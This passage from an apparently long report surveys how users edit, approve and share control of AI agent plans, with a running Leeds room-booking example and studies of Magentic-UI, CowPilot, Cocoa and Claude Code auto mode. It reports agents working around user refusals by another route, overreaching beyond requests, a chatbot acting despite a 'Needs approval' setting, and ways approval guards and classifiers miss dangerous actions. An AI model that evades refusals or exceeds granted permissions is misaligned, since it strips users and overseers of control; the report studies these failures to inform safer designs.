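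The developers scored stability as the share of boxes outside the damaged part that stayed the same. The three narrower methods scored 1.000 on every kind of damage, and rewriting the whole plan scored between 0.973 and 1.000. Rewriting the whole plan was far more stable here than replanning was in the travel study, because here the model received the old plan and an instruction naming the boxes to change.

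The small shortfall still matters to a user. At the lowest score, 0.973, a plan with five other boxes would have an unrequested change in roughly one in seven revisions, and the user wouldn't know which revision had it.

The table shows the share of correct answers when the agents ran the repaired maths plans, by the repair that each plan needed.

| Repair needed | Whole plan | Selected part | Selected part, full view | Edit operations |
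|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a missing box | 0.860 | 0.128 | 0.378 | 0.268 |
| Correct a box's description | 0.860 | 0.900 | 0.880 | 0.907 |
| Correct a box's agent | 0.860 | 0.800 | 0.720 | 0.860 |
| Merge two boxes in sequence | 0.860 | 0.857 | 0.900 | 0.370 |
| Merge parallel boxes | 0.760 | 0.020 | 0.400 | 0.167 |
| Average | 0.840 | 0.545 | 0.657 | 0.553 |

These scores leave out repairs that software could not fit back into the plan, which inflates the average for the edit operations. In 53 of the 250 attempts with edit operations, the model wrote an invalid one. If those count as wrong answers, the average falls from 0.553 to about 0.44.

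The narrower methods did well when the repair stayed within one step, and mostly badly when it changed how steps connect. Suppose the Leeds graph has lost step 4, which writes the invitation. The user selects step 3 and types "after this, write an invitation naming the room". The model is given only step 3, with no information that step 5 needs an invitation, and it isn't allowed to add an arrow to step 5. It writes a sensible new step that doesn't connect to any later step. Steps 1, 2 and 5 are unchanged, so the stability score is perfect, but the agent has no invitation to send.

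The results suggest that the model made errors partly because it couldn't see the rest of the plan. When it could read the whole plan, its accuracy rose from 0.128 to 0.378 for a missing box and from 0.020 to 0.400 for parallel merges. The fixed connections seem a less likely cause. When the developers let the model change them, average accuracy fell to 0.187 without the whole plan in view and 0.506 with it. Being able to change the connections seems to have given the model more ways to break the plan.

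Edit operations failed for another reason. Each operation applies to the plan left by the previous ones, so the model has to keep track of a plan it never sees written out, and an early mistake carries through to the end. The method does produce a list of every change, which a user can check line by line.

The developers worried that artificial damage might favour one method, so they also tested 51 plans that GPT-3.5 Turbo had got wrong on its own. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, played the user and described the repair. Rewriting the whole plan led to a correct answer in 20 cases, and rewriting only a selected part did so in one. The faults were often spread across the plan, and rewriting a part was a harder task because the simulated user also had to find the right boxes to select.

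Faulty first drafts may become rare. Out of 200 plans each, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 67 wrong, including 16 that software could not read, while GPT-5-mini got five wrong. But a better first draft will still need repair when a user changes their mind. A planner newer than GPT-4o might also do much better at all four methods.

For a short plan, the best-supported approach is for the model to rewrite the whole plan with the old one in view, and for ordinary software to compare the two and mark the differences. MAPGEN could move activities as little as possible because it had formal rules defining which moves were legal. Without such rules, forbidding the model to change most of the plan keeps those parts the same, but the resulting plan may not run.

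### When the old plan is worth keeping

Tewari works out mathematically when an agent should repair a plan and when it should start again. His model covers steps that fail, such as a booking that falls through, but much of it also applies to steps a user edits.

He starts with the steps that a broken step puts in doubt, which are the step itself and every step that depends on it, directly or through others. In the Leeds graph, a change to step 3 puts steps 3, 4 and 5 in doubt, and a change to step 5 affects only itself. If each step is equally likely to break, the average number in doubt is

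1 + *R*/*n*

where *n* is the number of steps and *R* is the number of pairs in which one step depends on the other. In the Leeds plan every step depends on all the earlier ones, so *R* is 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 and the average is 3. No five-step plan can have a higher average. Five unrelated steps would have an average of 1.

A plan with fewer dependencies is therefore easier to edit. If the Leeds plan had separate steps for choosing the room and paying for it, only the payment and sending steps might need to change after a later edit to the payment, and the user could keep the invitation they had already read.

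The average is an upper estimate, because a new step may supply exactly what the old one did. For example, paying by invoice instead of card doesn't change the invitation. The method also checks only the steps after the edited one. If the user asked for the room nearest the station, the agent would check steps 4 and 5 but wouldn't return to step 2 to get the missing distances.

Tewari then puts a price, *σ*, on every step that a revision adds or removes. The price stands for the trouble that changes cause people who rely on the plan. A repaired plan that is worse than a fresh one is still worth keeping if

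*σ* ≥ (*Δ* + *c*_R − *c*_P) / (*D*_P − *D*_R)

Here *Δ* is how much worse the repaired plan is, *c*_R and *c*_P are the costs of repairing and replanning, and *D*_R and *D*_P are the distances of the two new plans from the old one.

Suppose a fresh Leeds plan would save the user three minutes compared with the repaired one, and both take equally long to produce. The repair adds or removes 2 steps and the fresh plan 6, so the user should keep the repair only if each of the 4 extra changes would take them more than 45 seconds to deal with. Reading a one-line step takes a few seconds, so the fresh plan is better here. The repair might be better if the user had already sent the old plan to colleagues, who would need to hear about every change.

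As language models reduce the resources needed for planning, *c*_P falls towards zero and the case for replanning gets stronger. If neither replanning nor changing the plan carries a penalty, the best policy in Tewari's model is to replan at every disturbance, as long as the goal is still worth pursuing. He concludes that designers should measure how much each revision changes the plan and penalize the agent for it, because otherwise the agent has no reason to keep what people have approved.

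Tewari also considers a fixed amount of effort for reviewing any revision, however small. It applies equally to repair and replanning, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Repair therefore saves the user little effort unless the interface shows which steps changed, because otherwise they have to reread the whole plan.

Repeated edits complicate the choice between repairing the plan and planning again. Tewari assumes that every repair makes the plan a little more awkward to work with, and calls the accumulated awkwardness "patch debt". If patch debt can grow large enough, the best policy is to repair the plan several times and then make a new one. A user who has changed the Leeds plan six times might welcome a clean version, even though it would differ a lot from the old one.

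Tewari ran thousands of computer checks on the mathematics of these results, but none involved real agents or users. Designers would have to choose *σ* themselves, and the answer depends heavily on it.

### Steps that the system replaces by itself

When an edit leaves the later steps of a plan incoherent, Cocoa automatically replaces them with new ones. This happened 14 times in a lab study of 16 researchers. Edits therefore often disturb the rest of a plan, but this count doesn't measure whether the new steps were better than the old ones would have been with small corrections.

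A user could lose work this way. Suppose the Leeds user had added "mention the step-free entrance" to step 4 before rewriting step 3. If the system then replaced steps 4 and 5, that instruction would be in the new steps only if the model happened to include it.

Some participants wanted to keep the steps that Cocoa had replaced because the results could still be useful for reference. In a later week-long study, one researcher was glad to work only on improving the next step, without repeating a search that had found papers they already knew were relevant. Feng and colleagues suggest that future systems let users branch a plan, swap steps in and out, and mark steps as checkpoints to explore from. They add that Cocoa's document format makes this difficult because it is linear and can't show two versions of a plan side by side.

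A simpler remedy would be to keep the old steps until the user accepts the new ones. Plover, which never changes executed steps, already shows a proposed plan beside the current one. This takes almost no extra work for pending steps, because the agent hasn't acted on either version. Seeing both versions, the Leeds user could accept the new step 5, which waits for a confirmed booking, and keep the old step 4 with its note about the entrance.

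## Dividing the steps between the person and the agent

An edit can change who does a step without changing the step. The Leeds user may accept "book the cheapest and pay by card" but not want an agent to have the card. Some systems let users assign such a step to themselves before work starts. Others rely on the agent to ask the user to step in, or let the user take over at any time.

### A switch on each step

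In Cocoa, each step has a switch that assigns it to the agent or the user. The draft plan comes with default assignments, based on what nine doctoral students had said they would rather do themselves. The user can change any of them, even partway through a run. When the agent reaches a step assigned to the user, it stops, and Cocoa highlights the step in orange until the user finishes it.

The user's result goes into the same panel that would have held the agent's. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a researcher chooses a few starting papers herself. She looks through the topics the agent found in step 1, searches for papers, and adds some that a collaborator recommended. The agent then works from her list as it would have from its own.

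Reassigning a step can make other steps unnecessary. Later in the same example, the researcher dislikes the agent's account of the themes in the papers, so she switches that step to herself, reads the papers and writes her own notes. The next step now repeats what she has done, so she deletes it. If the agent fails at a step, Cocoa alerts the user, who can do the step or have the agent try again.

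As with plan approval, no work gets done while the agent waits for the user, so it helps to put the user's steps next to each other. The agent stops once if the user takes steps 3 and 4, but twice if the user takes steps 2 and 4.

### When Magentic-UI may ask the user

Magentic-UI treats the user as one member of its team of agents. The orchestrator reads a written description of each member when it decides who should act next. The 2025 version describes the user as the person who set the task, and who can use the same browser as WebSurfer but can't write or run code. Under this description, the orchestrator may ask the user to clarify the task, help when it is stuck, or complete a CAPTCHA, but it should first do its best with the other agents.

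Under this rule, WebSurfer would normally try to book the Leeds room itself. Mozannar and colleagues say that users can reword, add, delete and reorder steps, but they don't mention a control for changing a step's agent. A user who wanted to pay in person would probably have to write "ask me to pay" into the details of step 3.

The description affects how often the system asks the user questions. Without the instruction to try the other agents first, the orchestrator could turn to the user at the first difficulty. If the description said to ask whenever a choice depends on taste, the orchestrator should ask which room the user prefers. When Mozannar and colleagues tested the system without people, they removed the user from the team, so the system couldn't ask at all.

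The researchers chose their wording by trying the system informally and report no comparison with other wordings, so the effect of changing it is unknown. They note that improving the wording systematically is hard because there is no way to tell when the right moment to ask would have been.

They did measure how often the system asked a simulated user for help on 162 questions from GAIA. When the simulated user had notes on how to solve each question, the system asked for help in 10% of tasks, an average of 1.1 times in each of those tasks. When the simulated user ran on a stronger model than the agents, the system asked in 4.3% of tasks, an average of 1.7 times in each. The agents ran on the same model both times, so the rate doesn't depend on the agents alone. The simulated users also commented on the plans, which may have improved the plans and left the agents stuck less often.

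The rule misses cases where the agent is wrong but not stuck. One participant in the Magentic-UI study wanted to know the cost of visiting the Seattle Aquarium, and the agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington state. The description allowed the agent to ask a clarifying question, but it didn't. Five of the 12 participants wanted more such questions when a request was vague, and two preferred to get several at once.

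Microsoft's current page on Magentic-UI describes a newer version whose orchestrator runs on the user's device, so the rule for when the agent asks the user may have changed.

### Taking over without a plan

A user can also take over a step without being asked. In Magentic-UI, users do this by clicking in the agent's browser. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of an employee booking a shuttle to work. The employee interrupts the agent to pick a different seat, lets it continue, and later types in the payment details when the agent asks for them.

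*CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a browser extension in which the user and the agent take turns without a shared plan. The agent proposes one action at a time, highlights the button or box it would use, and gives its reason. If the user doesn't object within five seconds, the agent goes ahead. The user can also pause the agent, do something else on the page, and press a button to let it resume.

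During the pause, the extension records what the user clicks and types. The raw record includes stray actions, so a language model cleans it up and rewrites each action in the format the agent uses for its own. When the agent resumes, it chooses its next action based on the current page and the combined history of its own and the user's actions. In one example, the agent couldn't find a forum called "space" in a long list. The user opened the forum, and the agent went on to find the right post and its comments.

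Because CowPilot has no plan, there is no list of steps to go out of date, but the user also can't reserve a step in advance. A Leeds user who wanted to make the payment would have to be watching when the agent proposed it and object within five seconds. If the user does nothing, Cocoa's agent stops at the user's step, while CowPilot's agent carries on.

Huq and colleagues tested CowPilot on 27 tasks from WebArena, with three of the researchers as the users:

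| Who did the task | Success | Agent's actions per task | Person's actions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone (GPT-4o) | 48% | 5.5 | 0 |
| Person and agent (GPT-4o) | 95% | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| Person and agent (Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model) | 81% | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.9 |

With GPT-4o, a person who did 15% of the actions roughly doubled the agent's success rate. The pair's lead over a person working alone is much less certain, since it was fewer than two tasks out of 27. The users had built the system, so they probably knew when to step in. With the weaker model, the person did almost half the actions and the pair did worse than a person alone, so sharing a task with a poor agent may not be worth it. Agents have improved a great deal since GPT-4o, so people should need to step in less.

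### Who hands back, and when

A larger study followed, with 20 people who each used CowPilot for 20 tasks. Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, measured how often people handed control back, meaning that the agent took at least one more action after the person had stepped in. They then sorted the participants into four groups:

- Hands-off users rarely stepped in.
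- Hands-on users stepped in often and regularly passed control back and forth.
- Collaborative users stepped in selectively, fairly early, and consistently handed back.
- Takeover users stepped in rarely and late, and tended to finish the task themselves.

The researchers set the software to find four groups, so the number isn't a finding. But the differences between the groups affect what an agent needs to learn from the user. The agent usually has nothing left to do after a takeover user steps in, but after a collaborative user steps in, it has to continue from a situation it didn't create.

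Huq and colleagues also trained models to predict when a user would step in, so that the agent could ask at those moments and otherwise continue. This replaces a written rule like Magentic-UI's with one learned from users' behaviour. Prediction proved difficult, and their best model scored 0.30 out of 1 on the steps where people had stepped in. The score penalizes both missed interventions and false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.29 without this training.

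Even so, 16 people who used an agent with such a model rated it 36.8% higher on average than earlier participants had rated CowPilot. Twelve of the 16 had never used CowPilot, so the comparison is mostly between different people and is weak evidence that the predictions helped.

### The Leeds user pays for the room

Suppose the Leeds user takes step 3. The agent finds three rooms and lists their prices, and then the user books one and pays. The user picks the room nearest the station because two guests can't walk far, and moves the start from 10:00 to 10:30 because the room isn't free earlier. When the agent continues with step 4, it needs to know more than that step 3 is done:

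| What the user did | What may happen if the agent doesn't know |
|---|---|
| Paid for a room | The agent books and pays for another one |
| Chose the room nearest the station | The invitation names the cheapest room |
| Moved the start to 10:30 | The invitation gives the wrong time |
| Had two guests in mind who can't walk far | If the venue cancels, the agent replaces the room with the cheapest one |

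Whether the agent learns these facts depends on how the system passes information back. With a panel like Cocoa's, the user could write all four facts into the result of step 3. CowPilot's record would probably cover the first three if the user booked in the same browser, but it wouldn't include the reason for the choice or anything arranged by phone. In Magentic-UI, the agent can look at the page the user left open, but the user has to explain the rest.

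Plover doesn't yet add the user's own actions to the plan, so step 3 could still be pending after the user has paid. *Plover* favors making corrections through the plan rather than by hand, because this leaves a record of what changed and why. A user who has paid by hand should delete step 3 and write the room and the time into step 4.

Taking over the payment doesn't necessarily keep the card details private either. Magentic-UI sends screenshots of its browser, including anything the user types there, to the company that provides the language model, and Mozannar and colleagues advise users not to log in to websites through the agent. CowPilot records typed text and passes it to a language model for cleaning, so the record could include a card number unless something filtered it out. It is safer to pay in a separate browser, but the user can't count on the agent to notice what happens there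 and has to tell it what it needs to know.

### Working at the same time

An agent that keeps working while the user acts has more to work out. In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied professional designers who shared a canvas with an agent in Figma, a design program. Their first prototype compared the canvas before and after each round of work but couldn't tell the designer's changes from the agent's. It sometimes misread or undid the designers' edits, and designers who had seen this happen stopped intervening.

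The second prototype, CLEO, keeps separate records of what the user and the agent have done. It changes its plan only if the user's actions conflict with the plan or point in a new direction. Twelve designers used it for 255 requests, and in about a third of these they worked on the canvas while the agent was still working.

The designers' edits could mean different things. A designer who changed the spacing around one item might want only that item changed, or might be showing the agent how to treat all similar items. Some designers copied the agent's unfinished work to develop it separately, so the agent didn't need to change its plan. Others did one of the agent's pending tasks while it worked on another, and the agent needed to remove that task from its list. Son and colleagues recommend that agents distinguish these cases, but they didn't measure how reliably CLEO could do so.

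### Which steps suit the user

Steps that need passwords or payment details are the clearest ones to assign to the user. Feng and colleagues suggest assigning password steps to the user even when the agent could do them, to reduce the risk. In the Magentic-UI study, however, two participants liked the idea of the system knowing their passwords, two wanted full control of sensitive information, and one wanted a mixture. Human help can also fail. Websites rejected CAPTCHAs that two participants had completed themselves.

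Judgement is less clear-cut. The nine doctoral students wanted the agent to search the literature but preferred to do the higher-level reasoning and synthesis themselves. Feng and colleagues say people may keep such work because they are better at it than the agent, or because they value doing it, as when a researcher reads important papers to develop their own taste. Better agents weaken only the first reason. Cocoa's users gave nearly everything to the agent in a short lab session but kept more for themselves over a week of real work.

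Personal preferences are hard to assign in advance because people often discover them along the way. Some of CowPilot's users realised they cared about the brand of toothpaste only when they saw the agent choosing one. Designers using CLEO also learned what they liked by watching the agent's unfinished work, and many found it easier to make a small visual change than to describe it. A switch set before the run can't help with a preference the user doesn't know about yet, so users also need a way to take over partway through.

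Repetitive searching suits the agent best. One Cocoa user estimated that summarizing 20 papers would take a person about a day and the agent a minute. Nine of the 12 participants in the Magentic-UI study expected to use such a system to gather information and then make the final decision themselves. But the user can choose only from the options the agent finds. Four participants were disappointed that the agent collected only the options visible at the top of a page and didn't scroll down. If the Leeds agent did the same in step 1, the three rooms it offered the user might not include the one nearest the station.

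## Approval checks before sensitive steps

The Leeds user can let the agent pay for the room and still keep the final decision if the agent has to ask first. Magentic-UI does this with action guards, which check every action an agent proposes before it happens.

### How the guard decides

The developer marks each kind of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible. The mark determines what happens next:

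- Always irreversible, such as uploading a file: the user must approve or refuse.
- Maybe irreversible, such as clicking a button: a language model, acting as a judge, decides whether to ask the user.
- Never irreversible, such as scrolling a page: the action goes ahead.

The middle group needs a judge because a click may open a menu or buy a plane ticket. The judge reads the proposed action and the history of the task, then answers only yes or no. Its instructions, which Mozannar and colleagues publish, tell it to require approval if the action could be hard to undo or could affect safety, privacy, important data or other people, and to require it in uncertain cases too.

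The Leeds plan might go through the guard like this:

| Action | Mark | Judge's likely decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type "meeting rooms Leeds" into a search engine | Maybe | Ordinary search, no approval needed | Runs |
| Scroll through the results | Never | Not consulted | Runs |
| Type the card number | Maybe | Sensitive information, approval needed | Asks the user |
| Click "Pay now" | Maybe | Purchase, approval needed | Asks the user |
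| Click "Send" on the invitation | Maybe | Email, approval needed | Asks the user |

In this example, the user gets at least one needless approval request, because typing the card number and clicking "Pay now" are separate actions and the user has to approve a single payment twice. The harmless spreadsheet in step 2 could cause another. The judge's instructions require approval for code that creates files the user hasn't approved, but they also list creating files among the things that don't need approval, and the judge should request approval when in doubt.

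The guard could also fail to ask for approval when it should. Suppose the venue's website has a button labelled "Hold this room", and the small print says a hold becomes a paid booking after 24 hours. The judge might classify the click as a harmless selection, and the agent would commit the user to a payment without asking. If a developer wrongly marks a kind of action as never irreversible, the judge doesn't check actions of that kind. Mozannar and colleagues don't report how often the judge makes either mistake.

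Researchers tested Magentic-UI on 24 adversarial scenarios, and no attack succeeded in its default configuration. Approval checks before sensitive steps were only one of its protections. It also asked the user to approve new plans, isolated its agents from the user's files, and gave them a browser without the user's passwords. Some attacks succeeded when the researchers turned the protections off. The tests didn't measure whether real people would refuse the requests they should refuse.

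### Approving a plan and approving an action

In Magentic-UI, accepting a plan doesn't approve the actions in it. A user who accepts "book the cheapest and pay by card" still gets an approval request before the payment. By then the agent knows the venue and the price, which the plan didn't include, so the second decision can be better informed than the first.

The guard also covers actions that the plan never mentions. Mozannar and colleagues often found that an agent did more in a step than the step's description suggested. For example, a step described as "Find three rooms" might include sending a venue the user's phone number through an enquiry form, and the guard should stop the agent before it submits the form.

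An edit can therefore add or remove approval questions. If the Leeds user adds "announce the meeting on the company website", there should be one more question. If they rewrite step 3 as "hold the room nearest the station, without paying", the payment question should disappear. If it appears anyway, the agent has departed from the plan, and the user has a last chance to notice. But the judge is instructed to look for harm, not departures from the plan, so the question could look the same as one about a payment the user wanted.

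An edit to an early step can also make a later action harmful. Suppose the user adds the guests' medical needs to the spreadsheet in step 2 and says that nobody else may see this information. In step 5, the agent asks to send the invitation with the spreadsheet attached. The request looks fine because the recipients are correct and the user expected an email, but approving it would reveal the medical needs to the recipients.

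Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied this kind of failure. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, of which six broke a rule that the user had set. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
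| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's rule and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. The gap between the last two rows could be due to chance. Half of the requests were unsafe, probably a far higher share than in ordinary use, so the volunteers had good reason to read carefully.

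Models have trouble with the same kind of case. *SEAM* (2026) tested computer-use agents by asking them, just before they committed to an action, whether it should go ahead. The question reduced harmful confirmations by 17 to 27 percentage points when the fact that made the action harmful was on the current page. It made almost no difference when the agent had read that fact in an email several steps earlier. Magentic-UI gives its judge the history of the task, but the judge may not connect an early step with the current one.

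### What users thought of the guards

The 12 people who tried Magentic-UI mostly wanted approval checks for actions with serious consequences. Four mentioned payments. Six thought the agent didn't need approval to add an item to a shopping cart, which is easy to undo. Two found the number of questions about right, and another two preferred more than strictly necessary.

Some also objected to approving plans they had just changed, or wanted a third choice besides yes and no. In the Leeds example, the guard might request approval to pay £240 for the cheapest room when the user wants the room nearest the station. The user can refuse, but that doesn't tell the agent what to do instead.

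The agent may also work around a refusal. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, refused several requests and saw the agent continue by another route, and couldn't tell whether it was still within the limit they had tried to set. In Leeds, an agent that can't pay by card might ask the venue for an invoice. It would help if refusing an action opened the pending step for editing, so the user could change the plan as well as stop the payment.

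Another possible third choice is a limited permission. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested ConLeash, a system that lets users allow an action within limits, such as sending emails only to addresses at one company. The 16 participants granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often with ConLeash as with the comparison prompts. The Leeds user could allow payments of up to £250 to venues in Leeds. This would be safer than the "Always Allow" button, which 13 of the 16 said they used just to get rid of prompts.

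### How often people approve

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. In contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Plans come up less often than permission prompts and are easier to read than commands, and rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for changes.

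Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than developers who were.

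*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

People refused more often in Yan's (2026) study of everyday tasks, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and people who had to approve every action refused about 60% of these. But an action beyond the request isn't necessarily harmful, and 30 of 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight.

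Other participants set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. For each, they could let the agent go ahead, make it ask first or forbid the action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9 but blocked only about 40% of excessive actions.

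The value of a guard depends on whether the user reads its questions. If *q* is the chance that an action is unwanted, *r* the chance that the user notices, *L* the loss and *c* the cost of the interruption, asking is worthwhile on average when

*q* × *r* × *L* > *c*

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the Leeds agent is about to pay a non-refundable £240 for the wrong room. Asking the user first saves £24 on average if they always notice the mistake, but only about £3 if they notice as rarely as Anthropic's testers did. Each needless question, such as one about a shopping cart, may also make the user less likely to read the later question about payment carefully.

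### Letting a model approve

AI labs have responded by giving most of these decisions to a model. Claude Code's auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans on 14 August 2026. Like Magentic-UI's guard, it first sorts actions by kind. Reading files and editing files inside the project usually need no check, while a classifier, another language model, reviews actions such as running shell commands and fetching web pages. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent normally looks for a safer way to continue instead of asking the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

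In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. In Anthropic's earlier tests, a quick first check wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower second check of the flagged actions reduced needless blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Those tests included only 52 dangerous actions, and Anthropic has since improved the classifier.

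In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For the Leeds meeting, a classifier could take "arrange a meeting" as consent to a non-refundable venue payment. The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions, so that the agent's explanations can't influence its decision. If the user rules out paying by editing the plan directly, and the edit doesn't reach the classifier as a message, the classifier has no record of that decision.

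OpenAI made a similar change to its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies Codex's requests to go beyond its sandbox, the restricted area where it works. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the limits on the main agent stay the same, and only the reviewer changes.

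These reviewers may spot danger better than a tired user, but they can't know a preference the user hasn't stated. Paying for the cheapest room is neither destructive nor unusual, so a reviewer might reasonably approve it even if the user would have preferred the nearest one. Users also need to know who is deciding. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that the products tended either to ask very often or to rely on a model that users could barely see or control. The Claude chatbot, for example, sometimes created an email draft without asking even though the user had set that tool to "Needs approval".

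### Protecting facts instead of checking actions

*Task-State Governance* takes a different approach. An editable plan lets the user say what the agent should do, but it has no obvious place for what must stay the same. The paper's system, TaskVM, lets the user state the desired result and the facts to preserve, and shows them beside what the applications currently display. For the Leeds task, it might look like this:

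| Item | Desired | Preserve | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room | Nearest the station, held for 14 May | | No room held |
| Bank card | | No payment to a venue | No payment |
| User's calendar | Meeting at 10:00 | Dentist at 16:00 | Dentist at 16:00 |

The agent has finished only when the observed state matches the desired state and the preserved facts still hold. A separate model checks this from fresh screenshots, without access to the agent's reasoning, and the agent's report of success doesn't count. If the user edits the task while the agent is working, the software discards any action the agent proposed under the old version but hasn't yet carried out.

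This check doesn't replace an action guard, because it runs on the screen after the agent has acted and might detect a forbidden payment only once the money has gone. It also covers only what the user thought to protect and what the screen shows. But a rule such as "no payment to a venue" still applies when the steps change, as it would in an editable task definition.

The researchers compared TaskVM with two agents that ran on the same model, GPT-5.6-sol. TaskVM met every requirement in 21 of 36 tasks, compared with 18 for an agent that acted directly and 17 for one that planned first. That difference of three or four tasks is small, and TaskVM took about 2.2 times as long as the agent that acted directly.

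They then asked 37 people, mostly students and researchers, to supervise an agent with TaskVM and with a chat interface. Everyone watched recorded runs, so the agent behaved the same way in both.

| Average or total | TaskVM | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling able to recover from problems, out of 7 | 5.56 | 4.63 |
| Trust, out of 7 | 5.54 | 4.36 |
| People who undid something | 11 | 2 |
| Interventions correct by the end of the task | 18 of 35 | 18 of 35 |

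People felt more in control with TaskVM and trusted it more, but their interventions were correct no more often. The researchers treat the equal scores as a sign that neither interface had easier tasks. Greater trust without better interventions isn't clearly an improvement. The study compared TaskVM with chat, so it can't show whether protecting facts works better than editing a plan or approving actions.

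Fourteen of the participants returned to use TaskVM with a live agent on their own tasks. They rated the workload at 15.5 out of 100, compared with the 25.2 they had given TaskVM in the first study. But in that study they had found TaskVM much less work than chat, while those who did not return had found almost no difference, so the returning participants already favoured it.

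## What current products let users change

Commercial agents offer fewer ways to change a plan than research prototypes such as Cocoa and Plover. Most commercial agents show a plan before the work starts and let the user revise it. To change the plan once the agent is working, the user usually has to interrupt it and type a message.

The table compares eight products, mostly as their makers documented them in November 2026. The Codex entry follows the June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Codex Manual*. Cieślak and Appleton (2026) add in *Chopin* that Codex asks users to approve or reject a plan they can't edit directly. *Adobe Firefly agent now plans the work and picks the AI model* (Constantin, 2026) describes the plan that Adobe's creative agent has shown since 10 November. The entry for Gemini Deep Research, Google's literature and web research agent, dates from 2025.

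| Product | What the user sees | Changes before the start | Changes during the run | What approval starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A written plan | By hand in a text editor, or in chat | Interrupt and type, or return to plan mode | Editing files, with checks that depend on the option chosen |
| Codex | A written plan, after questions | In chat or by annotation | Pause, send messages, or edit the text of the goal | Coding, within the sandbox and approval settings |
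| ChatGPT deep research | A research plan | The user can edit it | Interrupt to change the focus or the sources | Searching and reading |
| Cursor | A Markdown plan with to-do items | By hand in the editor, or in chat | Send messages, or revert and run a better plan | Writing code |
| GitHub Copilot | A plan file | By hand, or with comments in VS Code | Interrupt and redirect | Coding, with separate approval for individual actions |
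| Gemini Deep Research | A research plan | The user can ask for changes | None | Searching and reading |
| Adobe Firefly agent | A plan | The user can edit it | Not stated | Creative work, with a model that the agent or the user picks |
| Magentic-UI | A plan | By hand or in chat (2025 version) | Steer the agent or take over at any point | The steps, with another check before irreversible actions |

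The Leeds user wants to change step 3 after seeing the rooms the agent found. In most of these products, the user would have to do this by sending a message partway through the task, which might not replace the old plan. Magentic-UI, the prototype by Mozannar and colleagues, comes closest to the research designs. Its current version adds steps for monitoring something over a long period.

In the Codex app, a user can set a goal and edit it while the agent works. The agent pursues the goal until it finishes, pauses or needs more input. OpenAI suggests shaping the goal in plan mode first. A row above the message box shows progress and has buttons to pause or resume the work, edit the goal's text or clear the goal. When the user changes the goal, the agent has to work out which steps to change, much as CohortFlow does when a clinician corrects the definition of a patient list.

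When an agent has built the wrong thing, Cursor advises users to revert its changes, make the plan more specific and run it again rather than spend long correcting it. Cursor says this is often faster and gives cleaner results. The approach suits code, where changes can be reverted, but not a paid booking.

### What approval starts

Carelessly approving a plan in ChatGPT's deep research does little harm. OpenAI doesn't let the research make changes through connected apps, so the user risks some time and one task from a limited allowance.

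In Claude Code, the first option at the plan approval prompt approves the plan, but the permissions it gives the agent depend on the session. Normally, it starts auto mode. If auto mode isn't available, it lets the agent edit, move and delete files in the project folder without asking. If the user started the session with bypass permissions enabled, it turns off nearly all further prompts.

Copilot separates these decisions more clearly. Microsoft's *Plan work with agents in VS Code* says that approving a plan doesn't approve the agent's actions, and advises users to check the session's permissions before starting. The user can approve the plan and start the work, approve it without starting, let the agent continue autonomously, or reject it. If the user has written a comment but hasn't sent it, the software disables approval until they send or clear it. It also saves the user's hand edits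 to the plan file before passing on the approval.

The exception is an older type of VS Code session, which Microsoft will remove in February 2027. In those sessions, the button for starting with Autopilot also approves every file edit, terminal command and call to an outside tool. According to GitHub, the agent in Copilot's command-line version shows each edit before applying it, so the user has another chance to review the work after approving the plan.

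Some agents now start work when nobody is there to read a plan. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* for August 2026 describes tasks that begin when an email or a Slack channel message arrives. Any action that needs approval waits until the user reviews it. Adobe is previewing agents that do recurring work in the background, such as sorting new files, and asks the creator to review the plan first. One approval then covers many runs, including runs on files that didn't exist when the creator read the plan.

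### Inside Claude Code's plan mode

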